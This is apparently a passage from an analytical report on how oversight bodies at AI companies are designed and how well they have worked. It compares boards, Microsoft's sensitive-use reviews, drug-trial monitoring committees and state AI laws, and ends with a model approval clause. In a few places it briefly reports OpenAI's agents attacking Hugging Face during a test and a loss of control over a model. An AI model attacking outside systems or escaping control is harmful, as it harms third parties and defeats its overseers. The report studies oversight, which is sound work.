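The most important documents are also unavailable, including DeepMind's 2014 agreement with Google, the review terms that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed, the 2024 resolution on the SSC's powers, and the full WilmerHale report. Terms that look vague from outside may be clear to the people who signed them, or the reverse.

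At Anthropic, the limits on the trust's power depended partly on a private document. Before the company's stock market listing, its charter allowed certain board decisions to require the votes of either 61% of the directors or one particular director, apparently the investors' choice. The trust's four directors made up only 57% of the seven-member board, so they couldn't have taken those decisions alone. According to Fried and Reiter, the decisions were listed in an investors' agreement that Anthropic hadn't published.

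Accounts differ on which directors the trust had chosen. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, among the trust's four directors as of April 2026, and Chris Liddell among those elected by stockholders. Other accounts of the board imply the reverse. If Fried and Reiter are right, the trust's majority depended on one of the managers it was supposed to help oversee.

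## Which mandate designs held up better

An oversight body has passed a real test if it made its company do something the company didn't want to do and kept its powers afterwards. Meta's Oversight Board is the only one of the seven bodies that has clearly passed. Meta took down Hun Sen's video against its own judgement and still obeys the board's rulings. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has probably passed too. It delayed two models and can still halt others, though outsiders don't know whether OpenAI objected to the delays.

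Two other bodies partly succeeded. Axon paused its Taser drone, but only as most of its ethics board was leaving. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and lost most of its members within days. The rest either never won a major concession from their companies or have never had a known dispute with them.

Two passes are little to go on, and both bodies had several protections at once, so any ranking of individual design features is tentative.

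### Six features, ranked by the evidence

Mandates that make a short list of decisions binding on the company have held up best. Meta has kept its promise to obey its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. But the company chooses which decisions are binding, and Meta excluded decisions about its content rules.

The design that held up next best is a right of approval before release. The main evidence for it is the SSC's two delays. In their paper on the options for designing an AI ethics board, Schuett and colleagues consider the release decision one of the most important places to intervene. But the right doesn't protect against harm that happens before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Axon committed itself to drones in schools before it had a product to release.

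Schuett and colleagues warn that voting rules requiring a high quorum or a large majority can leave a board unable to make decisions. A deadlock blocks a release that needs the board's approval, but lets it through if the board only has a veto. The board also needs the right to call emergency meetings, because otherwise the company can act between scheduled ones.

The evidence for an outside enforcer is less direct. The SSC's present powers came out of negotiations with two attorneys general. But outside enforcement is slow. California sued OpenAI almost four months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Schuett and colleagues expect rights to be easier to enforce when they come from a company's charter or a special class of shares than when they come from a contract.

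A right to information is necessary but does little by itself. It didn't help DeepMind's health panel keep Streams out of Google, or help Meta's board discover the cross-check program before the company disclosed it. A duty on managers to report specified events would help more than a right to ask questions. Schuett and colleagues also advise boards to compare several sources, since managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' too negative.

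Secure funding has kept the Oversight Board operating while Meta's interest in it declined, but only for the years Meta had already paid for. The funding also couldn't prevent Meta from referring fewer cases.

Having someone other than management appoint members may be the most powerful feature, but it has the weakest evidence. Anthropic's trustees can elect most of the company's directors, but no known dispute has tested them. OpenAI's 2023 directors didn't owe their seats to investors either, and they lost to employees who could leave and a partner that could hire them. Schuett and colleagues think the first appointments matter most, and suggest that a special formation committee choose the initial members and that nobody be able to remove a member over a substantive decision.

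### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft has used a list of triggers and a pre-deployment review since 2017, but without an independent body. Its experience therefore helps show how well those two features work without the others.

The system began in 2016, when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Eric Horvitz, a senior scientist at the company, founded the Aether Committee. In 2017 one of its working groups proposed the criteria for a "sensitive use" of AI, according to *Aether Committee*, on Horvitz's website. In 2019 Microsoft created an Office of Responsible AI, which took over the reviews, and Aether now mainly advises on new problems.

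The 2024 edition of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* says employees must report a project if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. These criteria leave room for argument, but they are much more specific than "ethics" and apply to sales as well as products.

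Microsoft's training course *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes the next steps. The report goes to a local "Responsible AI Champ", an employee who gathers the facts and checks whether an earlier case provides an answer. If none does, a working group of experts considers the project, and the full Aether Committee can take up the hardest cases. Senior executives decide cases that are both novel and high-impact. In the newer arrangement, a Sensitive Uses Panel of specialists helps the office with such cases.

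The course gives the example of a law enforcement agency that wanted face recognition for traffic stops, prison check-in and tracking prisoners inside the building. The working group rejected its use in traffic stops because the technology wasn't mature enough to justify the harm from mistakes. It allowed a trial inside the prison, as long as people stayed in control and staff received training. The agency also had to consult Microsoft again before using the system for anything else.

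Smith described a similar refusal in 2019, possibly of the same request. VOA's *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software* reported that a California agency wanted face scans from officers' cars and body cameras. Microsoft concluded that police would have held innocent women and minorities disproportionately often. The company also declined to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House, an American democracy group, rated not free.

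In June 2020 Smith said Microsoft would not sell facial-recognition technology to any US police department until there was a national law (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*). Since its competitors IBM and Amazon had just taken similar steps, Microsoft's internal review may have had little to do with the decision.

Refusing a sale costs money, so these cases are decent evidence that the review can change what Microsoft does. They are weaker evidence that it can overrule the company's leaders. Smith had helped found Aether and was publicly calling for more regulation of face recognition, so he may have been glad to refuse the sales.

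The published numbers don't show which mandate designs held up better. Microsoft had received more than 900 submissions for review by its 2024 report, including 300 in 2023. The total passed 1,900 by June 2026, with more than 450 in the last twelve months, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). More than 30% of the latest cases involved AI agents or similarly autonomous software. These numbers suggest that employees use the process, but they don't show how many projects were refused. A count of how often executives approved something that reviewers had advised against would be more informative.

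According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), reviewers can also require changes, which often go beyond the company's general rules. One case was Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiology report. The feature is off by default, and a radiologist must approve each draft before it enters a patient's record. Like most published examples, Smart Impression is a product Microsoft wanted to sell and could still sell after the changes.

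In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the last members of a separate ethics and society team, which had helped designers put the company's AI principles into practice. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported that the team shrank from about 30 members in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that the chief executive and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly.

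The team had warned that Bing Image Creator could imitate living artists and had suggested blocking their names as prompts. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in several test countries without blocking the names. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI survived the layoffs. One likely reason is that risky projects had to go through its reviews, whereas designers could proceed without the advice of the team that was cut. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft was cutting 10,000 jobs at the time and moved most of that team's members elsewhere in the company. But it fits the case of Google's external council, which was easy to cancel because no product needed its approval.

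The remaining system depends heavily on the executives it is supposed to check. Scott, whom Montgomery had named as a source of the pressure to ship, co-leads Microsoft's Responsible AI Council with Smith. The council meets quarterly, and the company's responsible AI leaders regularly brief a board committee. But if Smith and Scott both think a launch is worth the risk, the reviewers apparently can't stop it.

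### Review boards in banks and hospitals

Few companies publish as much about their reviews as Microsoft does. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) studied how other organisations review their algorithms in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*. They contacted 35 people, partly through conferences and social media, and interviewed 17 between July and September 2023. All 17 worked with AI or data science, and the paper keeps them and their employers anonymous.

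Eight of the 17 worked with some kind of algorithm review board. Five of these boards, all in health or finance, could decide whether a project went ahead. The other three, at a government body, a technology company and a health organization, did not have that power.

Health and finance organisations already have regulators, formal approvals and staff who are used to waiting for permission, so a new board can join an existing process. This kind of integration was the most common reason interviewees gave for success, cited by ten of them. Six cited support from leaders. Thirteen mentioned financial tensions as an obstacle, and some said their organisations put fast deployment ahead of ethics.

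Review times varied widely. One financial company approved low-risk models almost instantly and took two weeks to a month to review complex ones. At one health organisation, the full process could last more than a year. The four-week delay in the hypothetical model release would be ordinary at either organisation, which suggests that AI companies find such delays intolerable partly because they aren't used to them.

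The study can't establish that the boards prevented harm. Seventeen people are a small sample, and those who volunteer to discuss responsible AI probably think better of it than most. None of them could say what number of reviews or rejections would count as success. One financial board measured success by the absence of public failures, which a board could also achieve by luck.

### Data monitoring committees in drug trials

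In medicine, data monitoring committees often prevail over companies even though their advice is not formally binding. Each committee is a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who examine a drug trial's results while it is still running. In many trials, the company paying for the research can't see which treatment is doing better until the end, but the committee can. The committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, and the company decides.

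Before the first look at the results, the company and the committee agree on a charter that sets when the committee will meet, which results it will compare and how strong the evidence must be before it recommends stopping. These rules are necessary because repeated looks raise the chance of a false positive. If researchers test an ineffective drug at the usual 5% level, that chance is 5% for a single test but about 14% if they test five times as the data accumulate and stop at the first positive result.

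The O'Brien–Fleming rule, a common solution, keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5% by requiring very strong evidence early on. It uses the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug had no effect. With five equally spaced analyses, the p-value must be below about 0.000005 at the first, 0.008 at the third and 0.04 at the last. Committees often accept weaker evidence when the drug seems to be causing harm, and members can use their judgement if an unexpected danger appears.

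In December 2006 the committee monitoring a trial of about 15,000 patients found 82 deaths among those taking torcetrapib, an experimental Pfizer heart drug, and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer had spent roughly $800 million on torcetrapib, but it accepted the committee's advice at once and abandoned the drug. No AI company is known to have made nearly as costly a concession to an oversight body.

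Pfizer had no contractual duty to obey the committee, but it had little choice in practice. Regulators would eventually have seen the same deaths, hospital ethics committees could have withdrawn their approval, and patients' families could have sued. A company that ignores its committee also has to explain why it continued the trial after its own charter called for stopping.

An outside agency can also back up a committee's advice. In March 2021 the committee monitoring AstraZeneca's American COVID-19 vaccine trial told the company and a US government institute it was concerned that the company had announced results based on outdated information. The institute made the concern public, and within days AstraZeneca lowered its efficacy figure from 79% to 76%.

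A similar charter would help in the hypothetical dispute over the cyberattack tests. Four successes in 50 trials are consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 19%, and one success with a rate from almost zero to about 11%, so neither result shows whether the model is above or below the 5% limit. In a test of 500 trials, a result of 8% would put the true rate between about 6% and 11%, and 2% would put it between about 1% and 4%. A charter could require the larger test in advance and assign the grading to people who don't know which result the company wants.

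The comparison is limited because deaths in a drug trial are easy to count, whereas nobody can run a trial that counts catastrophic losses of control over AI. The committee also monitors a single trial, not the company's choice of which drugs to develop. Companies usually select and pay the committee's members, so its influence can't come from independent appointment alone. The rule set in advance, the committee's exclusive access to the data and outside regulators seem to matter more.

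### What state laws add

Three American states have begun to back AI companies' internal oversight with some legal requirements. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as serious cyberattacks by an AI or an AI escaping human control. They generally have 15 days to report incidents that cause injury or damage, and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

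The law firm ZwillGen explains that the framework must also describe the company's internal governance controls. But the company chooses those controls, so it could comply by describing a committee of its own executives with no power to stop a release. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment.

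SB 53 is more useful to a body that already has power. CalMatters' bill summary says a large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, and the state can fine developers that don't follow theirs. If the framework requires a committee's approval for each release, bypassing the committee breaks state law as well as a promise. This also gives a cautious company lawyer a good reason to leave the committee out of the framework.

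The law also protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. Directors must receive these reports at least once a quarter.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to go further and require companies to monitor models during training and testing for incidents such as break-ins. This would cover the stage at which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as saying the extra costs could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the stronger rules might be necessary anyway.

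New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same revenue threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The shorter general deadline should help outsiders hear about incidents sooner, but it doesn't give a company's internal oversight committee any say over what the company does next.

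Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside check. From 2028, large frontier developers must undergo annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could presumably check whether a company had obtained the approvals its own framework required. But because the audits are annual, they might not find a skipped approval until months after the model went on sale.

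None of the three laws requires a company to create an independent oversight body or to let one block a release. Each company still decides what to promise, but the laws make those promises easier to check and, in California, riskier to break.

### A model clause and a military contract

A company that wanted to combine the better-supported features could adopt terms like these:

1. The company needs the committee's written approval before it releases a model above the capability limits in Schedule A or announces a date for doing so, restarts a test or training run after losing control of a model, or signs a contract that permits a use listed in Schedule B.
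2. The committee decides whether the risk meets the standard in Schedule C. It may approve, refuse or set conditions. It may not consider the company's revenue or competitive position.
3. Management and the directors make all other decisions, including those on prices, markets, partners and leadership. If a strategy decision also falls under paragraph 1, it needs the committee's approval as well.
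4. The committee settles any dispute about whether paragraph 1 applies. It has 14 days to do so, and the company waits.
5. Managers report every loss of control over a model to the committee within 24 hours. The committee may question any employee and hire its own experts, with a budget that the company pays three years in advance.
6. Nobody may change these terms or the schedules without the committee's consent. A named outside party may enforce them in court.

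The clause lists the events that need approval, some of which involve both risk and strategy, rather than sorting every decision into one or the other. The rule on announcements would have covered Axon's drone. The rule on restarts would have covered OpenAI's decision to resume testing on July 7 if the company had recognised the earlier incident as a loss of control. The rule on schedules would stop management from rewriting the principles its council applies, as Google did in 2025.

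Companies would have reasonable objections. A committee that interprets its own scope might gradually expand it, as Ben & Jerry's board arguably did. The schedules and the 14-day limit reduce that danger but don't remove it. The company would also have to find an outside enforcer. An attorney general can fill that role for a charity such as the OpenAI Foundation, but an ordinary company might have to give enforcement rights to the holder of a special share.

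Suppose a defence ministry offers the company a large contract, and Schedule B lists choosing targets, controlling weapons and mass surveillance. The clause would divide the decision as follows:

| Part of the contract | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Whether to work for the military at all | Management and the directors |
| Price and length | Management and the directors |
| Scheduling aircraft repairs | Management and the directors |
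| Suggesting targets for an officer to confirm | The committee as well |
| Permission for "any lawful use" | The committee as well, because it would include listed uses |

The last row matters most. Without it, management could classify a broad contract as a strategy decision, sign it, and leave the committee to object to particular uses after the ministry had paid for them.

Intelligence summaries are harder to classify. If an analyst uses the model to summarise intercepted messages and an officer later picks targets from the summary, the company and the committee could disagree over whether the model had only handled text or had helped choose targets. Paragraph 4 settles who decides, but the members would still face a difficult judgement within two weeks, perhaps about operations that the ministry won't describe to them. They could refuse approval until at least some of them had security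 clearance.

Schedule C might not help much either. It could require that a person confirm every target and that the system make no more errors than the method it replaces. Members who agreed that the system met both conditions could still disagree about whether any error rate is acceptable when the result is a death.

If the committee refused, the ministry could threaten to cancel all its other business with the company. The directors could then give up the contract, negotiate one without targeting, or ask the committee to reconsider, but they couldn't legally sign the original. The clause wouldn't help employees who opposed any military work, because it lets management and the directors decide whether to have the ministry as a customer.
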